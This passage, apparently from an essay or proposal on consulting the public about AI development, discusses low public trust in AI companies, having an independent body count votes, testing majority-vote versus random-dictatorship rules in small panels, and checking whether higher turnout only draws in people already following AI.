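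People may not believe the firmer promise. In the Public Record survey, 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The figure for independent experts was 43 per cent. The developer could therefore add a third invitation, in which an independent body counts the votes and publishes the result before the company responds.

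The voting rule would be harder to test. In a consultation of a thousand people, few would notice what they gained by joining under either majority vote or random dictatorship, so any difference in turnout would probably depend on how the two rules sounded. "We will pick one person's answer at random" may put people off even if they would each gain from it. In panels of about 25, the gains are large enough for a researcher to explain and for participants to care about.

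Turnout alone would not be enough to judge the results, because a binding promise might double it mainly by drawing in people who already follow AI closely. The sedative user would then be no better represented than before. The researchers would need to ask everyone for their opinion of the rule when they send the invitation, perhaps paying them a small fee, and then compare those who join with those who don't.
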